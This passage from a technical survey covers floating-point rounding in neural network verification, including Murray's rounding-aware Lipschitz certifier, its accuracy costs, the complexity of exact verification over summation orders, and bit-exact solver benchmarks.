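With 1,023 roundings and $\lambda = 5$, the bound is about $160u$ instead of $1{,}023u$, and the chance of exceeding it is below one in 100,000. That chance may still be too high for a forward pass, which contains many dot products. Raising $\lambda$ to 8 reduces it to about one in 40 trillion and increases the bound to about $256u$.

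The assumption that rounding errors are random is harder to defend. When a program starts from $2^{24}$ and adds 512 ones in float32, every addition rounds down and the total error is 512. Under the random model, an error this large has a probability of less than $10^{-110}$, but the program makes it on every run. Ordinary rounding is deterministic, and an attacker who sets the weights can give all the errors the same sign. The model does hold for *stochastic rounding*, in which the hardware rounds up or down at random with suitable probabilities. Even then, a large error is possible, and soundness for deployment requires the property to hold for every possible output. Probabilistic bounds are therefore more useful for choosing a number format than for proving that no execution fails.

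### From one sum to a whole network

Murray builds the worst-case bound into a certifier for classifiers. The certifier uses Euclidean distance, written $\|x' - x\|$, so the input region is a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$ rather than a box. In real arithmetic, a Lipschitz certificate is a single comparison for each competing class $i$:

$$m_i(x) > L_i\,\varepsilon.$$

Here $L_i$ is a Lipschitz constant for the margin $m_i$. If the margin at $x$ exceeds the largest possible drop, it stays positive throughout the ball.

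To allow for rounding, Murray keeps this comparison and separately bounds how far any floating-point execution can stray from the real-arithmetic network. For every representable input in the ball, the *radius* $r_\ell$ limits the length of layer $\ell$'s exact output vector, and the *deviation bound* $D_\ell$ limits the distance between the layer's exact and floating-point outputs.

The formulas use the *spectral norm* $\|W\|$ of a weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. For a ReLU network, leaving out a minute allowance for products that underflow, they are

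$$r_0 = \|x\| + \varepsilon, \qquad r_\ell = \|W_\ell\|\,r_{\ell-1} + \|b_\ell\|,$$

$$D_0 = 0, \qquad D_\ell = \alpha_\ell D_{\ell-1} + \beta_\ell,$$

$$\alpha_\ell = \|W_\ell\| + \kappa_\ell\,\big\|\,|W_\ell|\,\big\|, \qquad \beta_\ell = \kappa_\ell\,\big\|\,|W_\ell|\,\big\|\,r_{\ell-1} + u\|b_\ell\|,$$

$$\kappa_\ell = (1+u)^{n_\ell+1} - 1.$$

The factor $\alpha_\ell$ is how much the layer can magnify the errors it receives, and $\beta_\ell$ is the new error it adds. The exponent $n_\ell + 1$ is the maximum number of roundings that one term can go through: one for the product, up to $n_\ell - 1$ for the sum, and one for adding the bias. The absolute values $|W_\ell|$ appear because rounding errors may not cancel where the exact terms do.

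The last layer needs a bound on the margin rather than on the whole output vector. If $w_y$ and $w_i$ are the rows of weights for the predicted class and a competitor, and $D$ and $r$ belong to the last hidden layer, the margin can be wrong by at most

$$E_i = \big(\|w_y - w_i\| + \kappa\,\big\|\,|w_y| + |w_i|\,\big\|\big)D + \kappa\,\big\|\,|w_y| + |w_i|\,\big\|\,r + u\,(|b_y| + |b_i|).$$

Murray computes this once for the input itself, with $\varepsilon = 0$, to get $E^{\text{ctr}}_i$, and once for the whole ball to get $E^{\text{ball}}_i$. If $\hat{m}_i$ denotes a margin from a floating-point execution, then for any representable $x'$ in the ball

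$$\begin{aligned}
\hat{m}_i(x') &\ge m_i(x') - E^{\text{ball}}_i \\
&\ge m_i(x) - L_i\varepsilon - E^{\text{ball}}_i \\
&\ge \hat{m}_i(x) - E^{\text{ctr}}_i - L_i\varepsilon - E^{\text{ball}}_i.
\end{aligned}$$

The certifier runs the network at $x$ and accepts the input if the last line is positive for every competing class. It needs two rounding terms because the Lipschitz constant applies only to exact margins, so the argument must convert floating-point values to exact ones at $x'$ and exact values to floating-point ones at $x$.

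### Overflow and the size of the matrices

Overflow can also depend on the order of addition. The largest float32 number is about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. If a program adds $3 \times 10^{38}$, $3 \times 10^{38}$ and $-3 \times 10^{38}$ in that order, the first addition overflows to infinity. If the negative number comes second, the result is correct. Murray's check covers every order by bounding the sum of the absolute values of the products. If this bound, slightly enlarged for rounding and increased by the largest bias, fits within the format, no partial sum can overflow, whatever the order.

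The inputs to a layer include rounding errors from earlier layers, so their size is at most $r_{\ell-1} + D_{\ell-1}$. The certifier therefore takes each layer in turn, checks it for overflow using the previous layer's deviation bound, and then computes the layer's own deviation bound, which is valid because the check has passed.

These guarantees require that the computed spectral norms never fall below the true ones. Simple formulas give safe upper bounds, but on these networks they overestimate each hidden layer's norm by a factor of 4 to 16. Multiplied over all the layers, the overestimate is a factor of between ten thousand and ten billion. Murray instead uses *Gram iteration*, which repeatedly replaces a matrix $A$ by $A^\top A$. Each step squares the spectral norm, so taking the same number of square roots of a crude bound on the final matrix gives an accurate bound on the original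 norm. For the 2-by-2 identity matrix, whose norm is 1, the bound falls from 1.41 to 1.00008 in 12 steps. An earlier certifier by Tobler and colleagues did this in exact fractions, which took tens of hours for the first layer of an image classifier. Murray runs the time-consuming products in float64 and adds a bound on their rounding error, which takes 19.5 seconds for the whole network.

### A two-layer example

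The toy classifier has one hidden neuron, $h = \mathrm{relu}(2x_1 - 3x_2 + 0.5)$, and gives class $A$ a score of $2h + 1$ and class $B$ a score of $h$. At the input $(1,\ 0.5)$ the margin is 2. The hidden layer's spectral norm is $\sqrt{13} \approx 3.606$, and the margin's Lipschitz constant is the same because the two output weights differ by 1. For a radius of 0.5, the Lipschitz term is 1.803, which leaves 0.197 of the margin for rounding error.

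The hidden neuron has two inputs, so $\kappa \approx 3u$. Each output has one, so $\kappa \approx 2u$.

| Bound | At the input | Anywhere within 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the input, $r_0$ | 1.118 | 1.618 |
| Size of $h$, $r_1$ | 4.531 | 6.334 |
| Rounding error in $h$, $D_1$ | $12.6u$ | $18.0u$ |
| Rounding error in the margin, $E$ | $40.8u$ | $57.0u$ |

For example, $D_1$ in the last column is $3u \times 3.606 \times 1.618 + 0.5u$. The two margin errors add up to $97.8u$, and the certificate has 0.197 available to cover them. The total is 0.000006 in float32 and 0.048 in float16, so the certificate passes in both, easily in float32. In bfloat16 it is 0.38, so the certificate fails. The classifier is in fact safe in all three formats, because its exact margin is $h + 1$, which never falls below 1. The certificate fails in bfloat16 because the Lipschitz term takes up most of that margin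 before rounding error is counted.

### False certificates and why they fail the new test

A Lipschitz certifier is conservative by design, unlike the verifier that Jia and Rinard attacked, but rounding errors can still make it unsound. Murray showed this by finding counterexamples to Tobler and colleagues' certifier.

The search for these counterexamples starts from a test image and uses a standard attack to find a nearby point in another class. It then bisects the line between the two, looking for a point that the certifier accepts at some radius and a second point within that radius that the program classifies differently. It found 30 such pairs for each of three image classifiers, and Murray confirmed them all in exact fractions. It found pairs even in float64, at radii between $10^{-16}$ and $5 \times 10^{-15}$. Nobody would ask for a guarantee at such a small radius, but the pairs prove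 that the original test is not sound for deployment in any of these formats.

The networks that Murray altered by adding large biases are the more serious case. Up to 7.9% of their certificates were refuted at standard radii. The biases magnified the rounding error about a millionfold, which the old certifier can't detect because biases don't affect Lipschitz constants.

The biases affect the radius $r$. In the MNIST network, a bias of one million on each of 128 neurons makes $\|b\|$ about 11 million. With $\kappa = 129u$, each rounding term in the final test is at least 87 times the length of the vector $|w_y| + |w_i|$, so the new certifier accepts no test image for any of the altered networks at the standard radii. It also rejects every counterexample from the unaltered networks.

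### The cost in certified accuracy

A certifier that subtracts rounding terms accepts fewer inputs. Murray measures the drop in *verified robust accuracy*, the percentage of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the certifier accepts.

Part of the loss comes from multiplying one worst case by the next, so Murray also offers two modes that measure a float64 execution of the same network before deployment. The *hybrid-centre* mode tightens $E^{\text{ctr}}$ by measuring how far the last hidden layer in the deployed format is from the float64 one, then adding the float64 run's much smaller worst-case deviation. The *measured-radii* mode also replaces each $r_\ell$ with the size of the layer's float64 output, plus an allowance for movement within the ball and for float64 rounding. All results below are for networks that run in float32.

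| Network | Radius | Real arithmetic | Worst-case rounding | Hybrid-centre | Measured radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.28% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST (images of clothing) | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 78.94% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 25.57% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 59.98% | 61.97% |
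| EMNIST, 62 classes of characters | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 74.97% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes of characters | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 69.74% | 70.06% |

The loss is small except on CIFAR-10, where the certifier loses more than half of its verified accuracy and the measurements recover a little over half of that loss. CIFAR-10 differs in having larger inputs relative to the radius. This matters because the rounding terms grow with $\|x\| + \varepsilon$, while the Lipschitz term grows only with $\varepsilon$. For EMNIST, $r_0$ is 35 times the radius, and the average rounding terms are 8% of the average Lipschitz term. For CIFAR-10, $r_0$ is 207 times the radius, and the rounding terms are 109% of the Lipschitz term. Network size does not explain the larger loss, because the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 network.

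Width matters less. In Murray's HIGGS networks, the share of inputs that the certifier lost to rounding rose from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points as the hidden layers grew from 128 to 1,024 neurons. The measured-radii mode kept this loss to at most 1.4 points.

Some of this comes from covering every order. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 inputs, so $\kappa$ in the first layer is about $3{,}073u$. If the environment guaranteed balanced summation trees, it would be $14u$. Murray's experiments always use the larger figure, so they do not show how many certificates such a guarantee would save.

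Certifying one input takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds on a laptop. In float64, the certifier loses no certificates to rounding. In float16, it certifies no inputs, and it does not analyze the CIFAR-10 network because $nu$ is 1.5 in the first layer. The bound would still be correct there, but it would allow an error of about 3.5 times the sum of absolute values.

### Do the measured modes survive a change of order?

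Murray's theorems assume that the deployed network has one floating-point output for each input, so they do not establish whether a certificate that relies on measurements still holds when the order of summation changes. The three-line argument for the final test suggests that it does, under one condition.

Suppose a developer measures the margin at $x$ in one run, and a user later runs the network at $x'$ with a different order of addition. The argument uses the user's run only in its first line, where $E^{\text{ball}}$ covers every order, and the developer's run only in its last line, where $E^{\text{ctr}}$ connects the measured margin to the exact one. It never compares the two runs directly, so their orders need not match. The ball also contains $x$, so every later run at $x$ predicts the same class.

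In the hybrid-centre mode, $E^{\text{ctr}}$ depends on the hidden activations that the developer measured. It is valid for the run that produced them, so the margin must come from the same run. If the margin came from a GPU run and the activations from a separate CPU run, the measured deviation would describe the CPU run, and $E^{\text{ctr}}$ could be too small for the GPU run. The developer can avoid this by recording both in one forward pass or by using kernels that return identical bits in both runs.

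The measured radii add no further condition. They bound the size of the exact activations, which do not depend on the order of summation, and the deviation bounds that use them still assume the worst order. A developer cannot replace $E^{\text{ball}}$ with the deviation measured in one run, because $E^{\text{ball}}$ has to cover runs that nobody has measured.

### Comparison with GPUPoly

Murray compared the certifier with GPUPoly by verified robust accuracy on the five image networks. As shipped, GPUPoly can certify float64 executions with a float64 analysis, or float32 executions with a float32 analysis. The float32 analysis adds its own rounding error, so Murray built a third version that analyzes in float64 but widens the products by float32 amounts.

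| Network | Murray, real | Murray, float32 with measured radii | GPUPoly, real | GPUPoly, modified for float32 | GPUPoly, float32 as shipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% | 90.46% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% | 0.02% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% | 0.00% |
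| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% | 0.00% |

On CIFAR-10, GPUPoly certifies more than Murray's method in real arithmetic, but far less once it allows for float32 rounding. Murray attributes the loss to GPUPoly adding a rounding allowance to every product in its analysis. These allowances compound as GPUPoly substitutes the formulas of one layer into the next, whereas Murray's method adds its allowance to the final margin.

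Several features of the comparison favour GPUPoly. The modified version accounts for float32 rounding only in the products and treats the network's additions as float64, so it isn't a sound float32 verifier. GPUPoly also works with boxes, so Murray gave it the largest cube that fits inside each ball, which is a smaller region to certify. For MNIST, this cube lets each pixel change by about 0.01, a tenth of the radius in the tests by Szász and colleagues.

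However, the choice of networks probably favours Murray. All of them were trained with a method designed to produce good global Lipschitz certificates. Ordinary networks tend to have much larger Lipschitz constants, so the advantage might not carry over to them. Murray's method also takes less time per input, up to 16 milliseconds on a laptop processor, while the modified GPUPoly takes 92 to 547 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU. Murray's figure excludes computing the spectral norms, which takes 5 to 91 seconds for each image network but is needed only once.

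### What Murray's guarantee leaves out

The certifier handles dense networks (those in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer) with ReLU in the hidden layers. The theory also allows other activations that a computer evaluates exactly, such as the absolute value. Murray expects the theory to extend to convolutions, because they are also linear. Murray also expects residual connections, batch normalization and activations that round to need one extra error term each. Beuzeville and colleagues already model rounding in functions such as tanh by a relative error of $\ell u$, taking the constant $\ell$ from the software library's documentation. Their analysis covers one input at a time and assumes no overflow.

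The formula allows any order of summation for the products in a dot product, but it assumes that the program adds the bias after them, with a single rounding. Some kernels instead start the running total from the bias, which then goes through up to $n$ additions. By the same counting argument, $u\|b_\ell\|$ then becomes $\gamma_n\|b_\ell\|$, with a matching change in the last layer. This doesn't affect the unaltered MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, which have no biases, but it could matter for networks with large biases.

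Doubling $u$ extends the bounds from rounding to nearest to the other standard rounding rules, but does not automatically cover the sums inside tensor cores. Murray found that TensorFlow also departs from the bounds' assumptions. In float32 and float64, it replaces very small results with zero and offers no supported way to turn this off. Bounds that account for this have larger constants, but the difference is negligible in float32.

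Murray checked the theory with Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The formal proof fixes a sequential order of addition because the library it builds on does. The extension to every order relies on the short textbook argument at the start of this section. The formal proof does not cover that argument or the flush-to-zero version.

Murray developed both the proofs and the certifier with the help of language models. Rocq checks the proofs regardless of who wrote them, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of Python with no formal proof. On three networks, the certifier's real-arithmetic part exactly reproduces the outputs of Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier.

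### Solvers with rounding terms

A Lipschitz certificate is fast because it reduces a whole network to a few norms, and this is also why it can reject safe inputs. A solver that reasons about each neuron can be more precise, and it can allow for rounding in a similar way. The idea is to add an unknown error $e$ to each neuron's equation:

$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i + b + e, \qquad |e| \le \kappa\sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i|\,X_i + u|b|,$$

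where $X_i$ is an upper bound on $|x_i|$. If the solver proves the property for every allowed $e$, the proof covers every order of the products. In the toy classifier, $h$ can't be negative whatever the error is, and it is at most about 2.8 in the ball of radius 0.5. The two scores then contribute a combined error of about $18u$, so the margin is at least 0.93 even in bfloat16, where the Lipschitz test failed.

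Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) present a tool called FMIPVerify in *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP*. It replaces the floating-point network with one whose values are intervals of real numbers, wide enough to contain the rounding, and encodes that network as a mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) problem. Such a problem is a system of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, which lets it represent the two cases of a ReLU. They report a significant improvement over MIPVerify on floating-point networks. Such a tool covers every order of summation if its intervals use a bound like the one above, but only one order if they follow the roundings of a particular sequence.

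The solver's own rounding remains a separate risk, as Zombori and colleagues showed with their backdoor. Murray also notes that the FMIPVerify tests used images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels and networks about a tenth the size of those in the table.

*Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, a July 2026 workshop paper by Tsao and Talbot, addresses rounding errors in the solver itself. Their program, JET, keeps an interval for every value in the network and searches for an input that violates the property. It uses the network's equations in both directions, so a limit on an output can narrow the range of an earlier neuron. If narrowing the intervals does not rule out a region, JET tests the region's midpoint and then splits the region in half. JET rounds interval bounds outward so that it never discards a region because of its own rounding errors.

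JET found counterexamples for two small problems out of nine taken from a benchmark for checking verifiers, and reached the five-minute limit on each of the other seven. The GPU version of another verifier, PyRAT, wrongly declared the same two networks safe. This result supports careful rounding inside a verifier. But JET's equations describe the network in real arithmetic, so a "safe" verdict from JET would not cover the deployed network's rounding under any order of summation unless each equation included an error term.

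Teuber (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, works in the opposite direction, with neural networks that control physical systems. The proof models finite-precision errors as an opponent who can disturb the sensors, the computation and the controls by up to a fixed amount. Once the system is proved safe against this opponent, a separate tool searches for an efficient fixed-point implementation whose error stays within that limit. The safety proof does not depend on a particular order of operations, which matters only when showing that an implementation meets the error limit.

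## How much computation would an exact answer need?

A verifier that uses an error bound can reject a network that is safe in every execution, because the bound also covers totals that no program produces. An exact verifier would certify a network if and only if all its allowed executions are safe. The most direct method is to try every summation order, but this works only for very short sums.

### Counting summation orders

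The number of possible trees for $n$ numbers is

$$(2n-3)!! = 1 \times 3 \times 5 \times \dots \times (2n-3).$$

The formula counts $a+b$ and $b+a$ as the same addition. It gives about 34 million for ten numbers and about $8 \times 10^{21}$ for twenty. For 1,024 numbers, the count has 2,943 digits. *Computationally Inequivalent Summations and Their Parenthetic Forms* (2020) collects similar counts for several types of summation used in real calculations.

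A program can find the smallest total without trying every tree, because different trees share parts. The last step in any tree adds the total of one group of numbers to the total of the rest. Rounded addition never gives a smaller result when its inputs increase, so the smallest total for a given split is the rounded sum of the two groups' smallest totals. The program can therefore start with pairs, work up to larger groups, and store only the smallest total for each group.

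Computing the answer this way takes 28,501 additions for ten numbers and about 1.7 billion for twenty, which is still practical. But each extra number roughly triples that count, so a neuron with 784 inputs would need more than $10^{373}$ additions.

Repeated terms make the problem much easier. The hard test by Szász and colleagues adds 512 ones, $2^{24}$ and $-2^{24}$. Groups of these terms differ only in how many ones they contain and which of the two large numbers they include, so there are only about 2,000 different groups. A computer can find the smallest total of this sum almost instantly. This shortcut rarely helps with a trained neuron, because its products are mostly different from one another.

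### Listing the configurations of a real system

In real software, each kernel follows a rule that fixes the tree for every sum once the matrix shapes are known, unless the kernel uses atomic additions. If each of $L$ layers can use any of $k$ such kernels, there are up to $k^L$ combinations, but only $k$ if one setting fixes the kernel for every layer.

Suppose a float32 network has two hidden layers, each with a neuron that adds 1, 1 and $2^{24}$, and then a bias of $-2^{24}$. Their outputs are $h_1$ and $h_2$. The second layer also passes $h_1$ on unchanged, and the classifier's margin is $h_1 - h_2 + 1$. There are two kernels, one that adds the ones first and one that starts from $2^{24}$.

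| Kernel in layer 1 | Kernel in layer 2 | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones first | Ones first | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| $2^{24}$ first | $2^{24}$ first | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ones first | $2^{24}$ first | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| $2^{24}$ first | Ones first | 0 | 2 | −1 |

If one setting controls both layers, only the combinations in the first two rows are possible, and the network is safe. An autotuner that times each layer separately could also choose the combination in the last row, which gives the wrong class.

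The classifier that Szász and colleagues modified has four layers of weights. With three possible kernels for each layer, it would have 81 combinations, which a verifier could check one by one. A network with 32 layers would have about $1.9 \times 10^{15}$, and checking them all at one second each would take about 59 million years. If a single setting applied to all layers, the verifier would need only three checks.

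Bound propagation can avoid the exponential growth. At each layer, the verifier computes the ranges once for every kernel and keeps the smallest lower bound and the largest upper bound. This covers every combination in $kL$ layer calculations, or 96 for the 32-layer network. But the combined ranges don't record which kernels occur together. In the example, the verifier finds that $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between 0 and 2, so the margin lies between −1 and 3. The verifier would therefore reject the network even if a single setting kept the margin at 1.

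On a server that generates text, the batch size can be the single setting. If the software chooses every kernel from the matrix shapes alone, a server that handles up to 32 requests at a time has at most 32 configurations for one chip and library version. Splitting prompts into chunks, reusing cached text, and using kernels whose results depend on a request's position in the batch all add more configurations.

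Checking a list of configurations is feasible if the list is short and the deployed system can't use a configuration outside it. The verifier also needs the summation tree for each configuration. FPRev can help reconstruct these trees, but *A Second-Moment Theory for Floating-Point Reduction Trees* points out that kernels, vector instructions, accelerator blocks and communication between devices can each contribute a different part of the tree. A complete list has to include all of these levels.

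### Proofs and conjectures about difficulty

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the work grows with the size of the input. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check fast, meaning in time that grows only polynomially. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for everything in NP. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists. *NP-complete* problems are both in NP and NP-hard.

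For a ReLU network in real arithmetic, the yes-or-no question is whether some input violates the property. Katz and colleagues claimed in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete when the property consists of linear inequalities. The claim was right, but *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repaired flaws in the proof. One flaw concerned the evidence for a "yes" answer. Writing down a violating input could take unlimited space because its values are real numbers, as *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) explains, so the repaired proof uses a list of which ReLUs are active. Once that list is fixed, the network is a linear function, and a linear program can quickly find a violating input if there is one.

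The proof of hardness turns logic puzzles into networks. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, small pieces of a ReLU network can compute the logical operations:

$$\text{not } x = 1 - x,$$

$$x_1 \text{ or } x_2 \text{ or } x_3 = 1 - \mathrm{relu}(1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3),$$

$$x_1 \text{ and} \dots \text{and } x_n = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + \dots + x_n - (n-1)).$$

For inputs between 0 and 1, the extra condition $x - \mathrm{relu}(2x - 1) = 0$ allows only 0 and 1. A verifier that could quickly decide whether such a network can output 1 could also quickly decide whether any formula of this kind has a solution. Manino and colleagues use these versions of the formulas to build test networks. NP-hardness describes the worst case, so it does not prevent verifiers from handling many large networks.

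Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that the verification problem is still NP-complete for networks with weights in a fixed-width format, so rounding does not move it into a harder class. A violating input can serve as the evidence because it has a limited number of bits. If the environment allows every summation order, the evidence is an input and one summation tree for each sum, and a computer can check it by running the network once with those trees. The problem therefore stays in NP, although a solver has many more possibilities to search.

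An earlier result seemed to show that rounding made verification much harder. It concerns *quantised* networks, which store weights and values as integers or fixed-point numbers with few bits. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, prove that verifying them is PSPACE-hard if the property can refer to individual bits. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and probably more.

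Their proof relies on giving the network very wide numbers. To encode a logical formula with $k$ "for all" variables, it uses numbers of $2^k$ bits, so that one number can hold a whole truth table. With 20 such variables, each number has more than a million bits, but the description of the problem stays short because writing down the width takes only 21 binary digits.

Henzinger and colleagues concluded that the extra difficulty came from quantisation, and that this helped explain why tools for quantised networks handled only small ones. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the more expressive properties. According to their results, PSPACE-hardness requires both bit-level properties and a bit width given as a separate number in the problem. If the weights are already stored in the chosen format, the problem is NP-complete even with bit-level properties. The earlier theorem therefore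 doesn't explain why verifying an ordinary 8-bit or float32 network takes so long.

Finding the best summation order is a separate problem. Kao and Wang (2000), in *Linear-Time Approximation Algorithms for Computing Numerical Summation with Provably Small Errors*, look for the tree $T$ with the smallest worst-case error, which they approximate by

$$E(T) = u\sum_{j=1}^{n-1} |I_j|,$$

where $I_j$ is the exact result of addition number $j$. For 1, 1 and $2^{24}$ in float32, this is about 1 if the ones come first and about 2 if $2^{24}$ does. When all the numbers have the same sign, a standard method called Huffman coding finds the best tree in time proportional to $n \log n$.

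When the numbers have mixed signs, finding the best tree may require finding groups that cancel exactly, and Kao and Wang prove that this makes the problem NP-hard. They also give a fast method whose worst-case error is at most $2(\lceil\log_2(n-1)\rceil + 1)$ times the best possible, or 22 times for 1,024 numbers.

A verifier needs the smallest and largest totals that a program can produce under its rounding rule, and the tree with the smallest error bound does not necessarily produce either. Szász and colleagues cite Kao and Wang's theorem as a similar result, but only hypothesise that finding these two totals is NP-hard.

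| Problem | Difficulty | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Find a violation of linear inequalities in a real-arithmetic ReLU network | NP-complete | Proved; later papers repaired the original proof |
| Find such a violation when the weights are in a fixed-width format | NP-complete | Proved by Alsmann and colleagues |
| Find a violation of a bit-level property when the width is a separate number | PSPACE-hard | Proved by Henzinger and colleagues |
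| Find the order with the smallest worst-case error, with mixed signs | NP-hard | Proved by Kao and Wang |
| Find the order with the smallest or largest total | NP-hard | Hypothesis of Szász and colleagues |

### Translating the program into logic

*Bit-exact verification* analyses the rounded operations of a particular program. A tool translates the program into a logical formula in which every float32 value is a row of 32 bits. For each addition, constraints link the input bits to the bits of the rounded result. The tool adds the condition that the property being verified fails, then passes the formula to an *SMT solver*, which searches for values that satisfy it. Any values the solver finds describe an input on which the program fails. If the solver proves that none exist, the property holds for that program.

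A program that adds $a$ and $b$ and then $c$ contributes two rounded additions to the formula. To cover every order, the formula can include an unknown $o$ that selects the tree:

$$s = \begin{cases} (a \oplus b) \oplus c & \text{if } o = 1,\\ (a \oplus c) \oplus b & \text{if } o = 2,\\ (b \oplus c) \oplus a & \text{if } o = 3. \end{cases}$$

The solver can choose $o$ as well as the input, so it proves the property only if no order leads to a failure. The formula now has six additions instead of two, and listing the trees is impractical for long sums.

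A more compact formula follows the definition of a reduction order in *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders*. In each of its $n-1$ steps, unknowns select two entries of the current list, and their rounded sum replaces them. This needs only $n-1$ additions, but the solver has to search through all the selections. Four numbers have 18 possible sequences of selections but only 15 trees, because a balanced tree can start with either of its two pairs. Ten numbers have about 2.6 billion sequences and 34 million trees. The search is smaller if all neurons in a layer use the same tree, since they can share the unknowns.

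Integer networks avoid these extra unknowns. The quantised networks that Henzinger and colleagues study add exact integer products and round only the final total, so every order of addition gives the same result if the register is wide enough. They started from an existing encoding that rearranges the sums to help the solver, which would be unsafe with floating-point addition. They then used interval bounds to remove cases a neuron can never reach and bits it never needs, and reused multiplications where weights were related.

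The robustness tests used a 6-bit MNIST classifier with 52,650 parameters. At the smallest radius, the solver finished all 99 problems, while the better version of the existing encoding finished 92. At four times that radius, the solver finished 55.7% of the problems, compared with 1.0% for the existing encoding. The median time fell by a factor of about 560, although each method's median includes only the problems it finished. Most of the gain came from the interval bounds and the removal of unreachable cases. The solver finished 318 problems with every improvement enabled, but only 88 when unreachable cases were left in.

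### NeuroCodeBench 2.0

Floating-point programs are much harder for current tools. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a benchmark of 912 C programs, of which 450 are safe and 462 are unsafe. Each verifier had 900 seconds of processor time and 15 GB of memory per program. On average, 11% of the verdicts were correct and 3% were incorrect. The other 86% were inconclusive because the verifier ran out of time or memory, stopped with an error or returned "unknown".

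| Category | Safe programs | Unsafe programs | Correct verdicts | Incorrect verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical functions | 42 | 16 | 16% | 14% |
| Activation functions | 44 | 13 | 25% | 16% |
| Single layers | 43 | 43 | 42% | 4% |
| Hopfield networks (which correct errors in a stored pattern) | 46 | 34 | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| ReLU networks that encode logic puzzles | 48 | 48 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
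| Networks that approximate a polynomial | 48 | 48 | 6.6% | 0% |
| Networks with a known Lipschitz constant | 54 | 54 | 9.8% | 0% |
| Networks that estimate probability densities | 22 | 13 | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning controllers | 103 | 193 | 3% | 0% |

The last two categories come from VNN-COMP, and Manino and colleagues translated them into C. Of the 208 problems that had a counterexample in the original format, 206 still had one that worked in the float32 program. The "safe" labels in these two categories are less certain, because they come from verifiers that analyse the real-arithmetic network.

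In many other categories, the researchers knew the right answers from how they had built the program or from exhaustive testing. The polynomial networks have a single input between −2 and 3, a range that contains about 2.2 billion float32 numbers, so the researchers could run each network on all of them. Two such inputs would have more than $10^{18}$ combinations.

The verifiers behind this average performed very differently. CBMC gave 371 correct verdicts and 121 incorrect ones, while ESBMC gave 162 correct and none incorrect. Most of CBMC's correct verdicts were "unsafe", which requires finding only one bad input. Across all eight verifiers, 215 of the 225 incorrect verdicts were false alarms. The other ten all came from a verifier called PeSCo, which declared unsafe programs safe.

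Some of the false alarms arose because the programs called functions such as the exponential without including their code. When the researchers supplied that code from the MUSL library, almost all the incorrect verdicts from CBMC and Pinaka on the affected programs disappeared, but the number of correct verdicts hardly changed.

Size was a harder limit. ESBMC solved only 6 of the 96 polynomial problems and 16 of the 108 with a known Lipschitz constant, and 10 of those 16 used the smallest networks, with layers of four neurons. Newer versions have not improved steadily. The 2025 version of ESBMC gave 231 correct verdicts and ten incorrect ones, while the 2026 version gave 114 correct verdicts and no incorrect ones. Manino and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which software verifiers could not prove that different matrix multiplication algorithms agree for inputs larger than 10 by 10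 by 10. Proving that all summation orders agree would be a similar task.

### Cost and coverage

In the table, $k$ is the number of kernels and $L$ the number of layers. The last row describes Murray's certifier.

| Approach | Cost | Network size reached | Executions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-exact, floating-point C programs | Up to 900 seconds per problem, with 86% of verdicts inconclusive | Controllers with two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons, though few verdicts were conclusive | The order in the source code |
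| Bit-exact, integer networks | More than half of the problems finished even at the largest radius | 52,650 parameters | Every order, if the sums do not overflow |
| One configuration at a time | $k$ analyses with a single setting, up to $k^L$ if layers vary independently | The limit of the verifier used for each configuration | Those on the list |
| Bounds for each kernel, combined layer by layer | $kL$ layer calculations | The limit of the bound propagation method | Every combination of the listed kernels, with some safe networks rejected |
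| Error bound for any order | One analysis | Dense image classifiers with up to 3,072 inputs | Every order within the method's assumptions, with some safe networks rejected |

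## Can the variation be removed, and what does that cost?

A verifier that must cover many orders of summation tends to be slow or to reject safe networks. Another approach is to change the deployed system so that it has fewer possible executions. Engineers have found several ways to do this for language models, though mainly to make debugging and training more reliable.

### Batch-invariant kernels

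A server's batch size changes with its load and affects the order of summation. Thinking Machines therefore wrote kernels that add the numbers for each request in the same order in every batch. In PyTorch, operations that handle each number separately, such as ReLU, already give the same result in any batch. Only normalisation, matrix products and attention needed new kernels.

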